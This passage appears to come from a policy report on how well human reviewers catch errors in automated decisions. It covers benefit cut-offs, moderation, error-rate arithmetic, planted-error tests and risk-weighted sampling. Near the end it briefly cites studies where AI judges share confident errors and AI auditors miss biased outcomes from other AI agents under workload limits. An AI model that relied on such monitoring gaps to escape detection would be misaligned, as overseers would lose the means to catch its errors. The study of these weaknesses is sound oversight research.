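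They also argue that the DSA permits it. The Act's preamble calls for complaint-handling "systems" to be subject to human review, which they take to mean that a person need not look at each complaint. The wording of Article 20 supports this reading less, because it bans making "decisions" by purely automated means, and these are the reasoned decisions that platforms must send to each complainant. A platform that lets software reject complaints on its own therefore takes a legal risk, even if people supervise the software closely.

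Whichever reading is correct, an appeals officer at the benefits agency who finds a misread payslip should correct the award and record what went wrong. If three more appeals involve payslips from the same employer, the software probably can't read that layout, and a programmer can fix the problem for everyone. DLA Piper similarly recommends repairing the system after repeated successful appeals, as well as correcting the individual decisions.

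A fault that mainly affects people who seldom appeal may produce few complaints and go unnoticed, so the agency still needs a random sample to find it. Improving the system also helps future applicants more than the person who complained. That may be tolerable for someone whose comment a platform wrongly hid, but not for someone who can't pay her rent. Griffin and Stallman recognise this, and would generally let anyone who loses a whole account appeal to a person and communicate with the moderators.

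### Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until the government stopped them in 1972, on the basis of a questionnaire he had filled in and medical reports. He could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. To decide how much procedure the government owed him, it weighed

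- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, did not depend on financial need, so a temporary loss was less likely to leave someone destitute. Medical reports settled most cases, so an oral hearing would add little accuracy. Holding one before every cut-off would be expensive, partly because the government would have to keep paying ineligible people while they waited.

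According to Justice Brennan's dissent, lenders had in the meantime foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home and repossessed their furniture. Back payments could not have made up for those losses.

The two sides also drew very different error rates from the government's records. Officials had reversed 58.6% of one group of decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3% of decisions overall. People who appeal often have good reason to think they will win, so the higher figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in other decisions. The lower figure is also unreliable because it counts every unappealed decision as correct.

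The test binds government bodies in the US, but anyone can use it to think about review. It works best for setting a policy on a whole class of decisions, because the Court designed it for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Under the test, a hearing matters mainly for the accuracy it adds, and a person's claim to be heard carries little weight. An organisation should therefore be willing to offer somewhat more review than the test supports.

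Four features of a decision provide most of the information needed to apply the test. Two of them, stakes and reversibility, determine the private interest. Reversibility also largely determines when a review should happen. If a later payment would fully repair the harm, a review on request is usually enough, but if the person could lose her home before a review on request is finished, someone should review the case before the decision takes effect.

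How much a review can add depends partly on how much discretion the rule allows. When a decision depends on whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, a reviewer can consider reasons that the software has no field for, though two officers may judge the same excuse differently. When the rule is mechanical, a reviewer helps only if she can check the facts against evidence that the software lacked. If she has only the same data, the organisation would do better to spend the money on audits.

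The cost of review depends on how many decisions a person would review, which can be far fewer than the software makes.

All this can go into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrongful decisions put before a reviewer that she corrects, and the wrongful reversal rate, *r*, is the share of correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones. *H* is the harm from a wrongful decision, *K* the harm from a wrongful reversal and *C* the cost of a review. Reviewing every decision is worthwhile if

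*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *K* + *C*.

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents. The right side is the average harm it causes, plus what it costs.

### A benefit cut-off

As an example with invented figures, suppose the benefits agency's software flags 1,000 people's payments to be stopped in a month, and 5% of these cut-offs would be wrong. Payments are £900 a month and an appeal takes six months, so a wrongful cut-off leaves someone without £5,400 until the agency puts it right. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrongful cut-offs. They also wrongly reverse 2% of the correct ones, and each wrongful reversal costs the agency £5,400 in payments to someone who doesn't qualify. A review takes an hour and costs £40.

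The average review then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × £5,400 = £162 of harm. It causes 0.95 × 0.02 × £5,400 ≈ £103 of harm and costs £40, a total of £143. Reviewing all 1,000 cases protects 30 people and leaves 19 others with payments they shouldn't get. In money alone, the review is only just worthwhile, and at a wrongful reversal rate of 3% it would not be. Most of the cut-offs are correct, so even a small tendency to reverse correct decisions cancels much of the benefit, which is a version of Green's worry about human overrides.

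But £5,400 means far more to someone living on benefits than to the agency. If each pound a claimant wrongly loses counts twice as much as a pound the agency overpays, the review prevents £324 of harm and remains worthwhile at either reversal rate. The figure also leaves out evictions and debts that a refund can't undo. The agency should therefore require a review before it stops anyone's payments.

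The review will work better if the agency first tells the claimant why it plans to stop her payments and gives her time to send evidence. Otherwise the reviewer may have only the information the software used. If the claimant doesn't answer, the reviewer should try to reach her before treating her silence as proof that she doesn't qualify. For a one-off deduction of £5, the agency could skip these steps and offer a review on request, since it can easily refund the money.

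If all 1,000 cut-offs instead result from a new rule about savings, a lawyer should check the rule before anyone reviews individual cases. Reviewers who apply an unlawful rule will approve every cut-off, as with robodebt.

### A removed social media post

A large platform, by contrast, could not justify the expense of having a person review every comment before removing it. According to Griffin and Stallman, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. At two minutes per comment, YouTube would need about 85,000 full-time reviewers for comments alone, while Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's worldwide total at 15,000 moderators. The expense would be unjustified because most comments matter little to anyone but their authors, and a platform can restore one in seconds.

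The number of decisions is a weaker objection to reviewing complaints than to reviewing every removal. If users contested 1% of the removed comments, about 850 people could spend two minutes on each complaint, or about 4,250 people could spend ten, and a very large company could employ either number. Both the 1% and the review times are assumptions. If users contested 10%, the platform would need ten times as many reviewers, and two minutes may be too short for more than the quick glance that Griffin and Stallman criticise.

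Moderation decisions vary widely in how much judgment they require and how much harm a mistake can do. If the software removes an exact copy of a video that a person has already judged illegal, a second reviewer can add little unless the context differs, as it might in a news report. Satire often needs a reviewer who understands the joke and the country it comes from. A shop owner who loses her account may lose most of her customers, so she should be able to appeal to a person who can restore it.

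A reasonable policy would let the software remove posts without prior review, as long as the platform tells users why and gives them a simple way to complain. Trained staff would examine complaints about lost accounts and about posts whose meaning depends on context. Other complaints would get a quicker check, though in the EU that check should not be fully automated. Experts would also make a fresh decision on a random sample of all removals, including uncontested ones, and would need the authority to change the removal threshold.

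Timing can matter more than the number of reviewers. A post about polling station opening hours is useless if the platform restores it a week after the election. Staff should therefore review urgent complaints first, even if people with less urgent ones wait longer.

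## How many wrong decisions human reviewers catch

The benefit cut-off example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrongful decisions and reverse only 2% of correct ones. In some experiments, reviewers caught far fewer errors. Reviewers who catch few errors can still help, but if the system is usually right, they must almost never reverse a correct decision.

### When review lowers the number of errors

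The cut-off calculation weighed harms and costs, but counting only wrong decisions makes it simpler. Suppose a system makes *N* decisions, a share *p* of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. With a catch rate of *c*, she leaves *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) wrongful decisions in place. With a wrongful reversal rate of *r*, she adds *N* × (1 − *p*) × *r* new ones. The total falls below the original *N* × *p* only if

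*c* × *p* > *r* × (1 − *p*).

A reviewer's changes either correct wrong decisions or make right decisions wrong. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if more than half of those changes are corrections.

In a normal month, the benefits agency's software gets 200 of its 20,000 decisions wrong. Suppose reviewers check all 20,000, catching 30% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reversing 1% of the correct ones. They correct 60 errors, which leaves 140, but they also introduce 198 new ones, so the agency ends up with 338 errors instead of 200. Review would reduce the total only if reviewers mistakenly reversed fewer than about 0.3% of the correct decisions.

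A wrongful reversal rate of 1% is too high for the agency. Even if the reviewers caught all 200 errors, they would introduce 198 new ones by reversing correct decisions. Review can still add errors when the software is less accurate. After the faulty update the software makes 600 errors, and reviewers who still caught 30% of errors and wrongly reversed 1% of correct decisions would raise the total to 614.

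The result changes if the agency reviews only refusals. Suppose it refuses 4,000 of the 20,000 claims, and 160 of the 200 errors are wrongful refusals. Then 4% of refusals are wrong, and reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct if they wrongly reverse 1.25% of the correct refusals.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 160 | 40 | 200 |
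| Review of all decisions | 272 | 66 | 338 |
| Review of refusals only | 112 | 78 | 190 |

Reviewing only refusals, instead of every decision, reduces the total number of errors just slightly, but the remaining errors affect different people. Reviewers who check every decision take payments away from about 160 people who qualify. This can't happen when they check only refusals, and the mistakes they add are overpayments.

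This works because most of the errors in the example are wrongful refusals. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, reviewers would correct 12 and wrongly reverse about 40, and the total number of errors would rise to 228. The agency might still prefer that outcome if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than an overpayment.

### Physicians and planted errors

Biro and colleagues measured catch rates directly in a 2025 study of physicians. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and asked them to review and edit the drafts. Four drafts contained significant errors:

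- a typo in a drug's name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one physician caught all four errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) puts the catch rate at about a quarter to a third, both for missing information and for outright mistakes. At that rate, the benefits agency's reviewers would have to spoil no more than one correct decision in every 300 to 400 to avoid adding errors overall.

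Five of the twenty physicians noticed the problem with the sick child, but so small a sample is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The patients were fictitious, and a physician might take more care over someone she knows. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, so these physicians met errors far more often than someone reviewing a good system would. Their confidence did not match their accuracy, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

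Reviewers do better on some tasks. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. Individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so an organisation can't assume that its own reviewers match a published average.

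*For the record*, a review of clinical dictation software, reports the most favourable case, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably partly because a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. The break-even condition is also very easy to meet when most drafts are faulty. At an error rate of 63.6%, review helps unless the wrongful reversal rate is at least 1.75 times the catch rate, which is very unlikely.

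### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Legislators often rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan, which was tripled, and decided how much to pay back, as a stand-in for borrowing.

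The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how applicants would perform. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both traits.

In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 from the generic software. They earned more if they chose people who had performed well. The researchers told the generic software's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each trait.

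The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair software showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic software favoured men and discriminated against Italians. For gender, then, removing the bias from the software worked better than warning people about it, but the fair software did not reduce bias by nationality.

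Even when the software's output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. It cost most participants money, because they would have earned more by always following either version of the software. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with software as without it, so the software's bias was added to theirs and neither cancelled the other.

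The experiment has two other limits. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, while a real recruiter could read a CV or ask a question. The researchers also measured how advice shifted choices across whole groups, so their results don't show how often reviewers catch individual wrong decisions. The results are strong evidence against relying on a reviewer to neutralise a biased system, but they provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would notice an error such as a misread payslip.

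### Evidence from workplaces

Most research on oversight is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Workplace records can show whether people behave the same way in their jobs, but rarely show which decisions were right.

Health professionals seem much less willing to accept AI drafts at work than in Biro and colleagues' simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes other live trials in which few clinicians used the drafts and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

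This doesn't mean that they caught 80% of the errors. A doctor may ignore a draft because it is wrong or too long, or because she finds it quicker to write her own. Safety depends on how carefully she reads the drafts she does use, which the usage rate doesn't measure.

The evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that hiring managers studied the applicants whom recruitment software scored highly and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low scorers. Employers had told the ICO that their managers reviewed the scores. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score only glances at applicants marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

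Such a process catches almost none of the cases where the software wrongly scored an applicant low, however carefully the manager reads the other files. An employer could truthfully report that a person had spent hours reviewing applications, even though the review did nothing for the rejected applicants.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Human reviewers miss wrong decisions partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

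Agreeing is also usually less work than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Many organisations make disagreeing more work by requiring a written reason for every override but none for agreement. DLA Piper warns that this imbalance can turn an advisory tool into the real decision-maker.

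If reviewers didn't have to give a reason for reversing a decision, they might reverse correct decisions more often. It would be better to ask them for one line of evidence whether they agree or disagree with the decision. A reviewer who agrees with a refusal would then have to name the document that supports it, which makes it harder to agree without opening the file.

Reviewers struggle to stay alert when errors are rare. If a reviewer at the benefits agency checks 20 decisions a day and 1% are wrong, she sees about one error a week. If she catches 30% of them, she corrects one roughly every three weeks and may never learn about the ones she missed. Because she so rarely finds an error, checking seems like a waste of time. Review is therefore least reliable for the most accurate systems, where it also takes the fewest wrongful reversals to outweigh her corrections.

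Staffing often determines how much time reviewers have for each decision. If the agency has five reviewers who each work 150 hours a month, they can give each of the 20,000 decisions about two minutes. That may not be enough time to open the attachments, even if the agency's procedures require "thorough review." To spend ten minutes on each decision, the agency would need about 22 reviewers. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a single draft note.

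Some reviewers have only the information the software had, so they can't tell when a decision is wrong. Without other evidence, such as a payslip, they can only judge whether the output looks plausible. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying difficulty, which is that an organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly.

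Other reviewers see the error but can't act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

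An employer's priorities can also discourage careful review. During Australia's robodebt scheme, performance targets favoured issuing many debt notices over issuing accurate ones, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Training reviewers to recognise automation bias won't help much if their managers judge them by how many cases they close.

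### Conditions for effective review

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to disagree and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these into practical arrangements. The table lists some of these arrangements, each with a warning sign a manager could look for.

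| Condition | What the organisation can arrange | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Override controls within easy reach, and authority to halt the whole system | Reviewers can correct single cases but have no way to stop a repeated fault |
| Relevant information | Plain-language reasons for each decision, traceable to the underlying evidence | Reviewers see only the software's score |
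| Freedom to disagree | Written authority to override, a maximum workload per shift and protection from reprisals | Managers question overrides but never question agreement |
| Fitting intentions | Performance measures that include errors found, and training that uses real failures | Staff have targets only for the number of cases they close |

A reviewer who sees the software misread the same payslip layout for the fifth time should be able to stop it from processing more payslips with that layout.

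Explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers can make a bad answer more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, they chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The claimant's original documents are a safer aid for reviewers.

For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends that at least two people check each case independently. Whether this reduces errors depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two of the benefits agency's reviewers check every decision, each catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can change a decision alone, they catch 51% of the errors but wrongly reverse almost 2% of the correct decisions, so total errors rise from 200 to 492. If both must agree to a change, they catch only 9% of the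 errors but wrongly reverse almost no correct decisions, and the total falls to 184.

Neither rule is very good. The EDPS's checklist calls for a documented tie-breaker, such as a senior officer who settles disagreements. That officer would see about 480 cases a month, including 84 of the 200 errors, and could spend much longer on each case than someone reviewing all 20,000.

An organisation can put all these arrangements in place on paper and still have ineffective reviewers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) distinguishes checking off items, such as whether overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much, from testing whether oversight works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, users of the generic software still discriminated, even though an employer could have ticked a box to say that it had warned all of them about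 discrimination. The EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as proof of compliance. Like Green, it opposes launching a system that needs frequent human intervention.

### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations measure reviewers by their override rate, the share of decisions they change. In the notation above, this is *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*, so it includes both corrections and wrongful reversals.

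Suppose two teams each review the benefits agency's 20,000 decisions and change 258 of them, an override rate of 1.3%. Team A makes 60 corrections and 198 wrongful reversals, leaving 338 errors. Team B makes 180 corrections and 78 wrongful reversals, leaving 98. A manager who sees only the override rate would think the teams were equally good.

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. DLA Piper points out that it may mean the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much. Either could also explain why Spanish police officers using VioGén agree with it 95% of the time.

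Review times have a similar weakness, but they can show that a reviewer has not read a file, such as when she approves twelve pages in eight seconds. If she takes ten minutes, she may have read the file carefully or spent the time on something else.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure a catch rate, an organisation has to know which decisions are wrong. It can arrange this by planting errors:

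1. Staff choose past cases in which the documents clearly establish the right answer.
2. They give some of these cases a wrong output and leave the others correct.
3. They mix the cases into the reviewer's normal queue without telling her which they are, and make sure that no test decision reaches a real claimant.
4. They count how many wrong outputs she corrects and how many correct ones she changes.

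Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. This trains the screeners as well as testing them. Such feedback would also address a complaint from the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, who said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had been correct. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

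If a team catches 30 of 100 planted errors, its catch rate is 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. The errors should vary in difficulty and be infrequent, since a reviewer who meets one every hour will be more alert than usual. But planted errors test only for problems that somebody has thought of. A robodebt manager who believed in income averaging would not have planted a case in which averaging gave the wrong answer.

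Measuring the wrongful reversal rate takes many more cases. The benefits agency's reviewers must keep theirs below 0.3%. If their rate were exactly 0.3%, they would still have a 5% chance of reviewing 1,000 correct decisions without reversing any, so the agency would need about 1,000 correct test cases with no wrongful reversals to be reasonably confident that its reviewers meet the standard.

Checking real overrides takes less work. The agency can take 50 recent overrides and have an experienced officer decide those cases again. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are corrections. For Team A, the officer would find only about 12 corrections, and the agency would know that its reviewers were adding more errors than they removed. This test doesn't measure how many errors the team missed.

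### Blind second decisions

An organisation can find missed errors that nobody thought to plant as tests by drawing a random sample of reviewed decisions, including those the reviewer left unchanged. A second officer then decides each case from the original evidence, without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. If she knew their answer, she might anchor on it too, and her agreement would be weak evidence that the answer was right.

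If the two officers disagree, that doesn't prove the reviewer was wrong. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten outside clinicians showed at best moderate agreement on whether the errors an automated checker flagged were real. The agency should have a third person settle each disagreement, and should separately count the cases where the rules allow either answer.

This method is slow when errors are rare. After Team A's review, 338 of the 20,000 decisions are wrong, but only 140 of these are errors the team missed. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about two of the missed errors. The agency would do better to use planted errors to estimate the catch rate, and blind second decisions to find kinds of error to plant next time.

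The agency can also test how the software affects reviewers' judgement. The EDPS recommends periodically testing staff without the system's support. Suppose reviewers decide 200 old cases that the software got wrong, and they see its recommendation for a randomly chosen 100. If they get 60 of 100 right without the recommendation and only 30 of 100 right with it, the recommendation is halving their catch rate. The agency should then hide the recommendation until reviewers have recorded their own decisions.

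## Choosing cases when reviewers cannot see them all

At ten minutes a claim, reviewing all 20,000 of a month's decisions would take the benefits agency about 3,300 staff hours and cost about £133,000 at £40 an hour. Suppose it can pay for only 1,000 reviews, which would take 167 hours, slightly more than one full-time reviewer works in a month. The agency could choose decisions at random, choose the ones most likely to be wrong, or review the ones people complain about.

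### Random selection and ranking by risk

A random sample of 1,000 decisions contains about 10 of the 200 wrong ones in a normal month. Every claimant has the same one-in-twenty chance of a review, including people who would never complain and people wronged by a fault nobody has thought of. But about 990 of the reviews go to correct decisions.

The agency could find more errors by scoring each decision for its risk of being wrong and reviewing those with the highest scores. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* simulated this in August 2026 with census records. As a stand-in for selecting job applicants, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, relying partly on sex, race and age. In 0.9% of decisions, it rejected someone it would have accepted if they had belonged to the advantaged groups. The 5% of decisions with the highest risk scores included 55% of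 these rejections, while a random 5% included 6%. If the agency's scores worked as well, its 1,000 reviews would include about 110 of the 200 wronged claimants.

Most of the gain comes from the top of the list. In the simulation, the first 1% of decisions contained half of the harmed candidates, but finding 80% of them required reviewing the first 34%. For the agency, the first 200 files would contain 100 wronged claimants and the next 800 only 10 more. The error rate in those 800 files would be 1.25%, barely higher than in a random draw.

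Ranking also makes mediocre reviewers more useful. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions add more errors than they correct if they check every case. In the 1,000 top-ranked cases, they would correct 33 errors and add about 9, reducing the monthly total of errors from 200 to 176. In 1,000 random cases, they would correct 3 and add about 10.

The agency can use the same rates to decide how far down the list to go. If each review costs £6.67 and each mistake in either direction costs £900, a month's payment, reviewing a decision is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong exceeds about 5.6%. The first 200 files are well above that threshold, but the next 800 are not. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents and concludes that no single confidence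 threshold suits every kind of decision.

The 55% figure is probably too optimistic for a benefits agency. The simulation identified harmed candidates by changing their protected traits, and it ranked decisions by how much the same change affected the score. The agency has no such test for a misread payslip, so it would have to predict errors from past cases, which is harder.

A plausible ranking can also fail badly. In the same study, ranking decisions by how much of the score came from protected traits was worse than random selection at finding the decisions those traits had changed. An agency should therefore test any ranking on cases with known answers before using it in place of random selection.

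### Errors that the risk score misses

If the agency's software misreads a payslip and the risk score uses the misread income, the claim may look ordinary and nobody reviews it. The software's own confidence may not help reviewers find such errors. *Trace2Policy* (2026) examined 139 cases decided by software that handles appeals. The software was wrong in 36 of them and had reported high confidence in 23 of the 36, so a reviewer who opened only the less confident cases would have missed most of the errors. It reported high confidence about as often when it was right.

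A second AI model is not a fully independent check, because it can make the same errors as the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models that grade essays, chatbot replies and other text. They checked how other companies' models had graded the items on which one model was most confidently wrong. The other models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. For another model's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Grading text differs from deciding benefit claims, but an agency that reviews only the cases where two models disagree should expect to miss the errors they share.

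Some errors go unnoticed because nobody designed the score to detect them. US states face large financial penalties for paying the wrong amount of food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but none for wrongly refusing an eligible family, according to Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). The public data that states can use to build risk models cover payment errors among eligible households, so a model trained on those errors has no examples of wrongful refusals.

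The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, must by law review at least half of most types of approval before payment starts. It uses a predictive model to select them. The agency's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) describes a similar but discretionary review of refusals.

The Social Security Administration's reviews of disability approvals provide large-scale results, although state officials, not software, make the original decisions. In fiscal 2024 the agency reviewed 354,496 approvals, returned 4.1% to the states for correction and expected 1.6%, or about 5,700, to become refusals. Its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* puts the direct cost at about $60 million and the lifetime savings at $919 million. It also estimates that only about 3,100 of the 5,700 refusals will survive appeal.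 That is a reason to count reviewers' changes separately from confirmed corrections, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, because some people may win with new evidence.

### Waiting for complaints

Complaints provide information that a risk score lacks. A claimant knows what she earns and can send the payslip. If 100 of the agency's claimants appeal in a month and 20 are right, reviewers find an error in one appeal in five, compared with one in a hundred randomly chosen cases. But if the agency reviews only appeals, wronged people who don't appeal get no review, even when reviewers have time to spare.

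Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, shows how large this gap can be. Insurers often require approval before treatment. In 2019, patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). By 2024, the share appealed had risen only to 11.5%.

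The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 refusals from 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians examined the files and estimated that 13% of the refusals should have been approvals under Medicare's rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed fewer than a quarter of these wrongful refusals, mostly after appeals. The reversed cases made up 3% of all refusals, which left 10% that were wrongful and still in force.

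As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the error rate. Here the success rate was 80% and the error rate was 13%. Part of the difference may come from doctors sending missing documents with the appeal, which can lead an insurer to overturn a refusal that was correct on the original evidence.

In some settings, few people object to decisions. A court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side, when a person doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that only 6% of people sued over debts in the Superior Court of Los Angeles respond. They checked 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller judgment. If the court relied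 on defendants to point out these defects, it would rarely hear about them.

### Why some reviews must be random

If the agency reviews only the 1,000 decisions with the highest risk scores and finds 110 errors, its error rate appears to be 11%, when the true rate is 1%. It also learns nothing about the other 90 errors, so it can't tell whether the ranking is missing errors in the cases of a whole group of claimants. If it then trains the next risk score on the errors it found, the new score may miss the same kinds of errors.

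The IRS runs two kinds of tax audit, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains. The agency audits about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk model. It uses the model to help select other returns for enforcement audits, and it leaves their results out of the estimate.

An agency can also combine the two purposes in one set of reviews, provided it records each decision's chance of selection. It then estimates the error rate as

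(1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of decisions made, the sum covers the decisions reviewed, *yᵢ* is 1 if decision *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *πᵢ* is the chance that the agency would select it. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) gives its general form. A wrong decision with a 1-in-25 chance of selection counts as 25 errors when it turns up and as none when it doesn't, so on average it counts as exactly one.

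Suppose the agency reviews the 200 decisions with the highest risk scores and draws another 800 at random from the remaining 19,800. The top 200 have a selection chance of 1, and the reviewers find 100 errors among them. Each of the others has a chance of 800/19,800, so an error there counts as 24.75. The reviewers can expect to find about four, which gives

(100 + 4 × 24.75) / 20,000 ≈ 1%.

This plan includes about 104 wronged people, six fewer than reviewing the 1,000 highest scores would. The difference is small because this ranking works well only at the top. If errors were spread more evenly over the top 1,000, choosing a large share of cases at random would miss more wronged people.

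| Decisions reviewed | Wronged people included | Can the agency estimate the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | About 10 | Yes |
| The 1,000 with the highest risk scores | About 110 | No |
| The top 200, plus 800 at random | About 104 | Yes, with weights |
| 100 complaints | 20 | No |

The formula works only if every decision has a nonzero chance of selection and the agency knows that chance. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) states the same conditions. Cases with a small chance of selection get large weights, so if the random part happens to contain six errors instead of four, the agency's estimate rises by about 50 wronged people. The estimate also counts only the errors that reviewers find, so the random cases need the most careful checking, such as a blind second decision, even though most of them are correct.

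Henderson and colleagues tested a more gradual version on past tax returns that the IRS had audited at random. They grouped returns by predicted risk and drew more from the riskier groups, while keeping every return's chance of selection above zero. In these simulations, the method found about as much unpaid tax as selecting only the returns with the highest predictions, and it gave an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the total. When they selected only the highest predictions and used a model to estimate the rest, the estimate was substantially biased.

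Critics of random tax audits object that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. A benefits agency reviewing randomly selected claims can reduce this burden by starting with the documents it already has, and it should not stop anyone's payments just because it selected their claim.

### When reviewers fall behind

Reviewers with too many cases may leave some unopened or rush through all of them. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a hospital after a disaster, in which some AI models assigned beds and others audited the decisions. The fictional patients came in pairs that differed only in one trait, such as nationality or religion. If one patient in a pair got a worse outcome, the decision was biased.

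With enough capacity, the AI auditors reviewed every biased outcome and caught 81.6% of them. When Arslan limited them to one review per time step, they reviewed only 65.6% of biased outcomes. They caught 85.7% of those they reviewed, which is not a statistically significant difference from the 81.6% they caught with enough capacity. The limit raised the share of biased outcomes that went unnoticed from 18.4% to 43.8%, almost entirely because the auditors never reached some cases.

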